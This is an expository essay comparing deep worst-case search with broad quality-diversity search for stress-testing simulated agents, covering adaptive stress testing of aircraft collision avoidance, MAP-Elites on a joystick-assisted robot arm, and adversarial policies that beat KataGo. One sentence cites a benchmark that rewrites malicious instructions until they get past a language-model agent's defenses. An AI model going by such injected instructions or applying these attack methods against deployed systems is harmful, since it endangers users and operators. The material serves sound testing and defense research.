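# Breadth or Depth in Agent Testing: Mapping Many Failures or Searching for the Worst One

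## Scenarios, severity and the test budget

Testing a trained agent in simulation means running it in many computer-generated situations to find out where it fails before anyone relies on it. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving program or a program that plays a video game. Often it learned its behavior by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The tester does not train the agent any further, but varies the conditions it faces, such as its starting position, the layout of the room and what other people or vehicles do. A scenario is one setting of all these conditions, and a run is one simulated episode of the agent in one scenario. Runs take computer time, so every tester works within a test budget, which is the total number of runs available.

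Testers disagree about how to spend the test budget. Some would put all of it into one search for the most severe failure they can reach. Others would collect many different kinds of failure and accept that most will be moderate, meaning that the harm is limited or the agent can recover. The most severe failures are catastrophic. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) clarifies that term with the example of a self-driving car company that judges a single at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles.

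### What a run returns

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, introduces the problem with a kitchen robot. A person steams vegetables and empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. This works every time in a user study. The robot is then moved to a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the distracted user forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks it up full, stretches toward the stove, reaches the load limit of its joints and drops it.

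To search for such accidents, the tester writes a scenario as a list of numbers $\theta$, here the positions of the objects and the parameters of a simulated user. The simulator runs the episode until the task is done or time runs out, then returns the severity $f(\theta)$, a single number that grows as the agent does worse. It also returns a set of measures $m(\theta)$, the features along which the tester wants variety. For the kitchen, Nikolaidis uses the user's rationality and the distance between pot and stove as measures, and the negative of task performance as severity.

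In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested software that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The software predicts which of two bottles the person wants and moves the arm toward it. Each scenario consisted of nine numbers: the table coordinates of the two bottles, and five sideways deviations of up to 5 centimeters in the simulated person's path. Severity was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds. One pair of measures was the distance between the bottles and the overall deviation of the person's path from a straight line. Each search had a budget of 10,000 scenarios, which took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads.

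Those scenarios play out the same way every time, so one run is enough to measure each one's severity. But many simulators have randomness in the agent or the physics, so the tester has to run each scenario several times and average the severity. At ten runs per scenario, 10,000 runs cover only 1,000 scenarios.

### Why random testing runs out

The obvious way to spend a budget is to draw scenarios at random and count the failures. Suppose a random run ends in failure with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one must bring that down to 0.05:

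$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 runs, the chance is less than 10%.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can prove. After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is $3/n$. Drug-safety analysts use this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Ten thousand clean runs make a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 implausible, but they don't rule out a lower one. Some formulas in the testing literature require many more runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box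 Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) bounds the same risk with Hoeffding's inequality, $2e^{-2np^2}$. This general-purpose bound is very loose for rare events, and at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 it requires some 18 billion runs.

Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated humanoids they had trained to stand without falling. The median of their five agents fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the rule above, a 95% chance of seeing a fall takes some 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training, which took fewer than 300,000. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to produce one fall. They also compared 50 snapshots of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not show which of those 36 was the most reliable. To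 show a crash rate below 1 in 100 million miles, the car company needs even more testing, about 300 million miles without a crash.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* likewise argues that ordinary testing of drones and autonomous ships can use up most of its budget on scenarios where nothing happens.

Random scenarios also cluster together. Two bottles placed at random on a table will usually be a moderate distance apart, and rarely very close or very far apart. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this behavior space distortion. In one of their tests, 10,000 random scenarios reached only 22.3% of the cells in a grid of bottle distance against the rationality of the simulated person's steering.

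The failure probability $p$ also depends on the distribution the tester draws from. Fontaine and Nikolaidis drew uniformly from fixed ranges, and a failure rate found that way is the share of the parameter space in which the system fails. It does not measure how often a real person would steer that way. To estimate the failure probability that a regulator or a buyer would care about, the tester must draw from the conditions expected in use. Random testing then gives an unbiased estimate, but very slowly.

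### Deep search and broad search

A search, as opposed to random testing, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. A deep search looks for the one scenario with the highest severity,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} f(\theta),$$

and every run serves that climb. Another name for it is worst-case optimization. A broad search first divides the range of the measures into $M$ cells, like the squares on a map, and looks for the most severe scenario in each of them:

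$$\theta_i^* = \arg\max_{\theta \,:\, m(\theta)\,\in\,\text{cell } i} f(\theta), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

The grid and the scenarios in it make up the archive. Researchers call this kind of search quality diversity or illumination. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes small changes to scenarios already in the archive and keeps a new scenario if it fills an empty cell or scores higher than the one already there.

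With unlimited runs, a broad search would also find the worst scenario, provided the grid spans the whole range of the measures. Every scenario falls in some cell, so an archive holding the worst scenario in each cell must include the worst overall. With a limited budget, a broad search has few runs for each cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's grid over bottle distance and path deviation had 25 × 100 = 2,500 cells, so their 10,000 runs averaged four per cell, while a deep search can put all 10,000 behind one target. Runs in one cell can also help the search in others, since slightly altering a severe scenario from one cell may produce a severe one in the next, but how much this helps is an empirical question.

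### Coverage, QD-score and maximum severity

Researchers score a search in several ways. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), which is typical of work on broad search, defines coverage as the share of cells that hold a scenario and QD-score (QD for quality diversity) as the sum of the severities in the archive, with an empty cell counting as zero. Maximum severity is the severity of the worst scenario found.

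$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{filled cells}}{M}, \qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i), \qquad \text{maximum severity} = \max_i f(\theta_i)$$

For example, two testers might have the same agent, the same budget and a grid of 25 cells. One runs a deep search and finds a single scenario of severity 100. The other runs a broad search and finds 20 scenarios of severity 10, each in a different cell.

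| | Filled cells | Coverage | QD-score | Maximum severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 1 of 25 | 4% | 100 | 100 |
| Broad search | 20 of 25 | 80% | 200 | 10 |

Which search does better depends on the metric. The broad search wins by a wide margin on coverage and by two to one on QD-score, but loses by ten to one on maximum severity.

QD-score needs particular care because it depends on the scale of severity. Squaring every severity in the example keeps the scenarios in the same order from mild to severe but changes which search wins. The deep search now scores 10,000, and the broad search scores 20 × 100 = 2,000. Adding up severities makes sense only if ten scenarios of severity 10 are about as bad as one of severity 100, and hardly anyone would say that ten dented bumpers are as bad as a dead pedestrian. Coverage and maximum severity give the same winners before and after the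 squaring.

Coverage has a different weakness, which is that a cell counts as filled regardless of the severity of the scenario in it. If the agent only truly fails at severity 50 and above, the broad search in the table covered 80% of the grid without finding one failure. The figure also depends on where the tester drew the grid lines. If the tester had split each cell into four, the same 20 scenarios would cover 20% of the new grid. Some cells may also describe impossible scenarios, such as two bottles closer together than their own width. Partly for such reasons, researchers have looked for scores that don't need a grid. Both *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) use the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different behaviors a collection contains. Both also report the mean and the maximum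 of the objective separately, so a reader can see when a search has gained variety but lost severity.

In one respect, the table shows a sharper contrast between broad and deep search than occurs in practice. A real deep search passes through many scenarios as it looks for more severe failures. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared methods, they sorted all of these scenarios into a grid after the search, so their deep search filled far more than one cell.

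### Three tasks in safety validation

Engineers who test aircraft and cars usually start from a yes-or-no definition of failure. For aircraft it might be that two planes come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A scenario in this literature is often a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each moment of the run. Corso and colleagues organize their survey around three tasks:

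- Falsification: find any scenario $\theta$ in which the system fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find $\arg\max_\theta p(\theta)$ among the scenarios that fail, where $p(\theta)$ is a model of how probable each scenario is in use.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{\theta \text{ fails}\}]$, the chance that a run drawn from that model ends in failure.

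Deep and broad search match this list only loosely. Falsification can stop at the first failure, however mild, while a deep search would keep looking for a worse one. Most-likely failure analysis ends with one scenario, as a deep search does, but usually a different one, because the worst crash may require a rare coincidence while the most likely may only scrape a wing mirror. *Adaptive Stress Testing* explains that engineers in a field such as autonomous driving want to find the most likely failure because they cannot eliminate failures completely and need to know which ones to expect.

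Uesato and colleagues point out that failure search needs only one failing scenario, while an efficient estimate of the failure probability has to sample from all the ways the agent can fail. This breadth differs from that of an archive, because a cell of severe scenarios that never occur in use adds as much to coverage and QD-score as any other cell but adds nothing to $P_{\text{fail}}$.

### Severity as a stand-in for harm

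Simulators do not compute harm, so testers have to choose a measure of severity that they can compute, such as lost reward, time taken, or how close two vehicles came. Corso and colleagues also describe robustness, a score for how far a run stayed inside a formal safety rule. The score is negative if the run breaks the rule.

Graded numbers like these are useful because a search can use the differences between them to move toward worse scenarios. The humanoid test recorded only whether the agent had fallen, and Uesato and colleagues say that several classical search methods would work poorly on such a signal. With a yes-or-no outcome, averaging over repeated runs turns severity into the probability of failure in that scenario. "Most severe" then means "most likely to fail," which is very different from "most harmful."

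The joystick experiment measured severity by how long the task took, up to a limit of 10 seconds. Every timeout got the same severity, so a deep search that had found one timeout could not improve on it. A timeout, the most severe outcome on this scale, was only an annoyance. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that a person could free the arm, with some effort, by pushing the joystick as hard as possible toward the right bottle. On the same scale, a dropped pot of boiling water would score no higher than a pot left beside the sink, because neither reaches the stove in time. A claim that one search reached higher severity than another is therefore only as informative as the severity measure.

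Testers disagree partly about what they want to know. Fontaine and Nikolaidis say they are typically not interested in the single worst scenario, such as a user who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way, because they consider it easy to find and unlikely to occur. The car company in Uesato and colleagues' example can't ignore the worst case, because for it one accident outweighs everything else. But much of the dispute is about facts. Does a broad search on a realistic budget reach the worst case, or does it stall at a severity of 10 out of 100? What has each kind of search found when researchers gave both the same number of runs? Do moderate and catastrophic failures share failure modes (the same causes or courses of events), so that mapping the moderate ones shows a tester where to look for the others? And how much should a terrible failure count if it will almost never happen?

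## The case for searching for the single worst failure

Testers who favor deep search argue that one failure can do more harm than all the others combined. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 moderate failures in a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and one catastrophic failure that does 10,000 units. Finding and preventing every moderate failure would remove about 9% of the total harm, while preventing only the catastrophe would remove the other 91%. When harm is this uneven, it makes sense to give up a lot of breadth for a better chance of finding the worst failure. This reasoning applies to the self-driving car company described earlier, but not to a company whose worst possible accident is a broken plate.

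A single confirmed catastrophe can also be enough to stop a release. Corso and colleagues point out that a safety requirement has the form "this bad event will not occur," so one run in which the event occurs refutes it. Engineers would learn more about what to repair from fifty further failures, but the refutation wouldn't be any stronger.

Some agents will also face people who want them to fail. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a long cycle in which each new defense stopped the known attacks and then fell to a new one, because an attacker needs only one undefended route. A failure's rarity in ordinary use matters little against such an opponent, because an attacker who knows how to cause the failure can repeat it at will. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites malicious instructions until they get past the defenses of a language-model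 agent, reports results without error bars, partly because repeated runs are expensive and partly because, by similar reasoning, one success already shows what a realistic attacker can do.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the worst scenario can return one that the tester learns nothing from. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the test vehicle's lane too late for any driving program to avoid a crash. The method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. This is still a deep search, but it optimizes for likelihood instead of severity.

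The method treats testing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. At each time step a learner sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the learner is the tester's search program, and the agent under test is a fixed part of the simulated world. A search goes like this:

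1. The simulator resets to a starting state, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. The search program chooses a disturbance $x$, for example a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next step or a turn by one of the pilots.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the agent under test respond. It then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run has come to one.
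4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the run ends in failure or reaches its time limit.
5. The search program adds up its rewards, adjusts its choices and starts another run.

The reward function has three cases:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward for reaching a failure, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that testers generally set it to zero. The miss distance $d$ records how far the run stayed from failure, such as the gap between two planes at their closest point. It gives the search a slope to follow before it has found any failure at all. The last case penalizes unlikely disturbances. Adding the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities,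 so a failing run scores

$$R_E + \log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

If $d$ is large enough, any failing run beats any run that misses, and among failing runs the most likely one wins.

One of the aircraft encounters the method found had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, whose natural logarithm is about −40, so with $R_E$ at zero that run scores about −40. If the miss distance is in feet, a run in which the planes pass 400 feet apart loses 400 points at the end, far more than ordinary, likely maneuvers could make up.

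*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a further reason to look for the most likely failure, which is that no other failure can be more likely. If $x^*$ is the most likely failing sequence, then $p(x) \le p(x^*)$ for every other failing sequence $x$, so a tester who finds that $x^*$ is extremely improbable knows that each of the others is at least as improbable.

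But this bound applies to each failure separately. If the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and a million sequences are about as likely, the total chance of failure is about one in a thousand. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their search can converge on a local maximum. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures than a tree search did. The tree search had therefore missed the most likely failure, and the likelihood of the one it found was not an upper bound for the others.

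The main test of the method used prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. The software had a hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of setting the disturbances directly. It built a tree of the seeds it had tried and favored branches that had scored well or that it had rarely visited. Replaying the seeds that led to a failure reproduces it exactly, which helps anyone who has to defend a decision to stop a release.

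The search ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In one, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot's plane began climbing from below the other. In the other 82 encounters, the testers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

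The likelihoods are only as reliable as the model that produces them. In another near collision, one plane turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. The testers judged this combination very rare in real operations, but the model gave the encounter about twelve times the probability density of the altitude crossing. Densities are hard to compare between encounters of different lengths, but a tester should not trust the ranking without checking it.

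Testers can also use the method to compare two systems. They run two simulators side by side from the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old, and reward the search when only the new system fails. If the new system is about to replace one that works, these failures are directly relevant to the decision to release it.

The standard reward doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure. Once the search has found a failure, however mild, it looks only for more likely ones. A tester who wants the worst case must define failure narrowly enough to include only catastrophes, or put severity into the reward. The flight management study rewarded both severity and likelihood.

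### Climbing with CMA-ES

For scenarios that are a fixed list of numbers, a tester can use a general-purpose optimizer. One that Corso and colleagues list as a ready-made tool for finding failures is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It works with a cloud of scenarios, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

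Here $\mu$ is the center of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ its shape. In each round, CMA-ES draws $k$ scenarios, runs them and ranks them by severity. It moves the center to a weighted average of the most severe ones and stretches the cloud along the directions that have led to higher severity. For example, if severity rises when two bottles move left together, the cloud lengthens along the diagonal where both positions change together. The cloud grows when successive moves of the center point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

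When a scenario consists of nine numbers, as in the joystick test, a round of CMA-ES typically has about ten scenarios, so 10,000 runs allow about 1,000 rounds. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of severities, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect the search. As the search goes on, the scenarios it samples usually cluster around one peak, and nearly all the remaining runs go there. On a deceptive landscape, where the slope leads away from the highest peak, the search may settle on a lower one.

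### Adversarial policies in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports the most striking result of a deep search, an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Here the scenario is the opponent's whole strategy, a run is one game, and severity is whether KataGo loses.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an opponent, called the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a randomly initialized network and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger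 ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary took 20.4 days of computation to train on a single graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that plays without look-ahead and is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary had more points under the scoring rules for computer Go.

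Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when that could still change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the corrected program, using 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one wins differently, by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

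This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the corrected program playing without look-ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than any human player, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It also won 72% of 50 games against the uncorrected KataGo examining 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet amateur players beat the adversary easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used the trick by hand to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

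Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Those years of ordinary play were in effect a very large random test under realistic conditions, yet they did not expose a failure that a deep search could then produce nearly every time. This is strong evidence that such failures exist and a dedicated search can find them. But Wang and colleagues did not run a broad search with the same compute, so their experiment doesn't show that one would have missed these failures.

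### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic trick was under way. The existing adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new versions for another 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate rose back to 47% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

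Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. New attacks succeeded against all three:

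| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024 version) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
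| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The adversary in this attack used 6% as much compute as its victim. In the arms race, the separately trained adversary used less than 5%, and the adversary from the final round used 26%.

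Still, the defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when its victim examined 4,096 positions per move. Each round of the arms race also produced a program that reliably beat the adversaries it had already faced. KataGo lost to new variants of the trick, although a human player would find the differences subtle and the variants no harder to counter. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, published in April 2025, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) again conclude that none of the three defenses withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

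### Measuring exploitability

Game theorists have a name for what these adversaries measure. The exploitability of a player is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. If $v^*$ is the result that perfect play guarantees and $b(\pi)$ is the best possible reply to a strategy $\pi$, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

Computing $b(\pi)$ means working through the whole game, which is impossible for Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, propose training an opponent $\hat{b}$ by reinforcement learning and using it in place of $b(\pi)$. No trained opponent can do better than the best one, so the result is a lower bound:

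$$v^* - v(\pi, \hat{b}) \;\le\; v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

A tester can therefore say that an agent is at least this exploitable, but never that it is at most this exploitable.

Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in small games, where the true value is known. Against a player making random moves in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, the method recovered 99.6% of the true exploitability with a lookup table and 86% with a neural network. In a much larger poker game, against a player who always calls, it recovered only 69%, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge recovered 99%.

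They also showed how much ordinary opponents can miss. In Leduc poker, a nearly perfect strategy won only 30% of what a worst-case opponent could have taken from a weak learned agent, because the strategy played safely and did not target the agent's weaknesses.

The chess tests by Timbers and colleagues suggest that a search can fail even when the agent has weaknesses. Their trained opponent could not beat any chess agent past an early stage of training, even though the fully trained agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. They think the opponent never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the same method did find an exploit, again at the end of the game and in the scoring. Wang and colleagues report that a later version won 90% of games against a Go program without look-ahead and 65% when the program ran 800 simulations per move.

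Exploitability alone doesn't distinguish a strong chess player who falls for one clever line from a player who always resigns, because both lose every game to the right opponent. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training it takes to find the exploit. Tseng and colleagues similarly consider an agent more robust if training an adversary to beat it takes more compute.

### When a deep search settles on one failure

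The main objection to deep search is that it finds one failure and misses the rest. The work on Go partly supports this. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were cyclic, and several of those searches had started from an adversary that already used the cyclic attack. The gift adversary started from an earlier training stage, before the cyclic attack had appeared, and it found a different failure in the same December 2023 version of KataGo that one of the cyclic adversaries targeted.

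A search that gets stuck can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the arms race, the adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 won relatively few games against their victims, which made those versions of KataGo look robust. But the final adversary beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably been stuck in local optima.

How much this matters depends on what the tester has to decide. When KataGo looks further ahead, the cyclic trick still works but the gift attack becomes less effective, so the searches that kept finding the cyclic trick were finding the worse of the two failures. One of those searches would have been enough to decide whether to release the program. Repairing it takes far more than one, because training against one form of the trick left KataGo open to others.

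The simplest reply to the objection is to restart the search from different places. The ACAS X test in effect did this by using 100 separate starting encounters, and the testers sorted the near collisions by hand into several kinds. But restarts have to share the budget. If a climb from a random starting point has a 5% chance of ending at a particular failure mode, then by the same arithmetic as for random testing, a tester needs about 3/0.05 = 60 restarts for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. With a budget of 10,000 runs, each restart gets about 167 runs, or about 17 rounds of CMA-ES instead of 1,000, and may stop well short of the peak. Restarts also may not find a different kind of failure. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the same early training stage against the winner of the arms race, it found a cyclic attack again.

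A tester can also fix each failure and search again. This is how Wang and colleagues got from the passing trick to the cyclic one. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did the same with a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. After retraining, successful attacks on the network's weakest point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A search program trained from scratch then found a new weak point.

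Searching again can take much more compute. The cyclic adversary took about 109 times as much compute as the passing one, partly because it also had to beat versions of KataGo that look ahead. In the arms race, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defenses. The new failure may also exist only in the repaired agent. Wang and colleagues ruled this out for the cyclic adversary by playing it against the original KataGo, where it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

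The tester can instead leave the agent alone and change the reward. Corso and colleagues note that a search can include penalty terms to encourage exploration. One such penalty lowers the score of any scenario that resembles a failure $\theta_j$ already on the list:

$$f'(\theta) = f(\theta) - \lambda \max_j \, \text{sim}(\theta, \theta_j)$$

The similarity runs from 0 for unrelated scenarios to 1 for copies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the first failure has severity 100 and an unrelated one has severity 60, then with $\lambda = 30$ a copy of the first still scores 70, and the search returns to it. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 lowers the copy's score to 50, so the search moves to the unrelated failure.

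The tester has to choose $\lambda$ before knowing these severities, and also has to decide what counts as similar. Two crashes may be similar because the cars followed the same path or because the same sensor failed. This decision is much like choosing the measures for a broad search, a step that a plain deep search avoids. The penalty can also make the search miss the worst case. If a scenario of severity 105 lies right beside the first failure, it scores only 55 with $\lambda = 50$ and ranks below the unrelated failure of severity 60. To avoid this, the tester has to find the most severe scenario around each failure before penalizing that area, which takes most of the runs that a plain deep search would have used.

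## The case for mapping many different failures

A deep search that penalizes repeats produces a list of different failures. Testers who favor broad search want such a list from the start, mainly because developers have to repair the agent after the test. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for failures that differ from one another rather than for as many as possible, because many failures may be versions of the same one, such as a car crash. They say different failures help developers improve the agent and show the range of wrong decisions it can make.

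Developers usually repair an agent by changing a line of code, a reward or a set of training examples, and the change can affect every scenario that fails for the same reason. Once they know a cause, they learn almost nothing from more crashes like it, so a tester helps them more by finding new causes to repair. Suppose one failure mode accounts for 99% of an agent's failing scenarios and ten others for 0.1% each. A tester who collects 100 failures at random will get about 99 of the common kind and has a less than 10% chance of seeing any particular rare kind.

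### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis adapted it to generate scenarios. In their joystick test it worked like this:

1. Seed: the search draws 100 scenarios at random, runs them and sorts them into the grid by their measures. If several fall in one cell, only the most severe stays.
2. Select: it picks a scenario from the archive, giving each the same chance.
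3. Perturb: it copies that scenario and adds small random changes, typically about a centimeter for the position of a bottle and half a centimeter for the simulated person's path.
4. Evaluate: the simulator runs the new scenario and returns its severity and its measures, which determine its cell.
5. Compete: the new scenario enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a less severe one. Otherwise the search discards it.

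Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. For example, the archive might hold a scenario in which the bottles are 12 centimeters apart and the arm takes 6 seconds. In a perturbed copy, the bottles are 11 centimeters apart and the arm takes 7 seconds. Each cell spans about 1.3 centimeters of distance, and the copy falls in a neighboring cell. It replaces the scenario already there if that one takes 5 seconds, but not if it takes 8.

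MAP-Elites maximizes severity within each cell of its grid, rather than only counting different scenarios. A scenario competes only with others in the same cell, so a 7-second delay with a nearly perfect user can stay in the grid even if a careless user in another cell causes a timeout.

The scenarios in the archive are also starting points for finding others, so Nikolaidis calls them stepping stones. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart, to explain why a search may need them. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backward. Similarly, a mild scenario may be one small change away from a severe scenario of a different kind. A search that keeps only the most severe scenarios would have thrown out the mild one.

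### Reading the map

Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how noisy a person's steering can be before the software fails, and how far apart two bottles must be for the software to tell which one the person wants. They couldn't learn either from a single worst scenario. Mouret and Clune make the same point about optimization in general. It may find a high-scoring solution without showing how the features of a problem relate to the score.

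In the joystick test, the arm finished quickly when the bottles were far apart and the person steered almost straight. Very noisy steering caused timeouts, as the testers expected, because the software could take the noise as a sign that the person wanted the other bottle. But the map also had timeouts in cells where the person steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed one of these and found that one bottle stood close behind the other. The arm reached the nearer bottle on its way to the farther one and stopped there.

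The testers traced both kinds of timeout to the part of the software that infers the person's goal from a cost function. The function assigned a constant cost while the arm was far from a bottle and a smaller, linearly falling cost once it came near. As soon as the arm approached the wrong bottle, that bottle's cost dropped far below the other's, and the software inferred the wrong goal with high confidence. When the testers removed the linear part, the arm reached the right bottle in both examples. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick.

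This is good evidence for the repair argument, but it also shows that different failing cells can share a failure mode. Two distant regions of the map had the same cause, so counting failing cells would have overstated how much there was to repair.

The map can help even before anyone repairs the software. Nikolaidis describes a map of joystick failures that showed no timeouts when the objects were more than a certain distance apart, however noisy the steering, so an owner could keep objects farther apart than that. But a cell with no recorded failures only means that the search found none there, and a few runs per cell are weak evidence of safety.

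The repair argument is also weaker for an agent that is one large neural network. People could read and edit the joystick software's cost function. To fix a network, developers usually have to retrain it, and training KataGo against the cyclic trick did not protect it from new variants. Nikolaidis hypothesizes that an archive of varied failures could be good training data.

### When severity misses the harm

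Another argument for breadth is that nobody knows beforehand which severity score captures the harm that matters. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) reports that researchers who run evolutionary searches often discover that they asked for something very different from what they thought. A deep search that maximizes the wrong score can use its whole budget on the wrong kind of scenario. A broad search keeps many kinds of scenarios, and a person looking through them may recognize a harm that the score missed.

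Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran a further experiment that illustrates this. They placed one target bottle and one obstacle on the table and tested policy blending, a simpler method that moves the arm by a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's own. They still scored severity by the time taken, which doesn't capture collisions. But they made collision one of the measures, so the archive had separate cells for scenarios with and without a collision.

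The search found collisions even with a nearly perfect user. If the person steers past the obstacle on one side while the robot plans to pass on the other, averaging the two commands can send the robot straight into it, although each path alone is safe. A search for the longest task time would not have ranked such a crash above a slow but harmless run.

In this case, however, the testers had thought of collisions in advance and could have included them in the severity score instead. A broad search gives less protection against a harm that nobody thought of, because it still keeps only the scenario with the highest severity score in each cell. If a dropped pot of boiling water and a pot left beside the sink fall in the same cell with the same score, the search keeps whichever it finds first.

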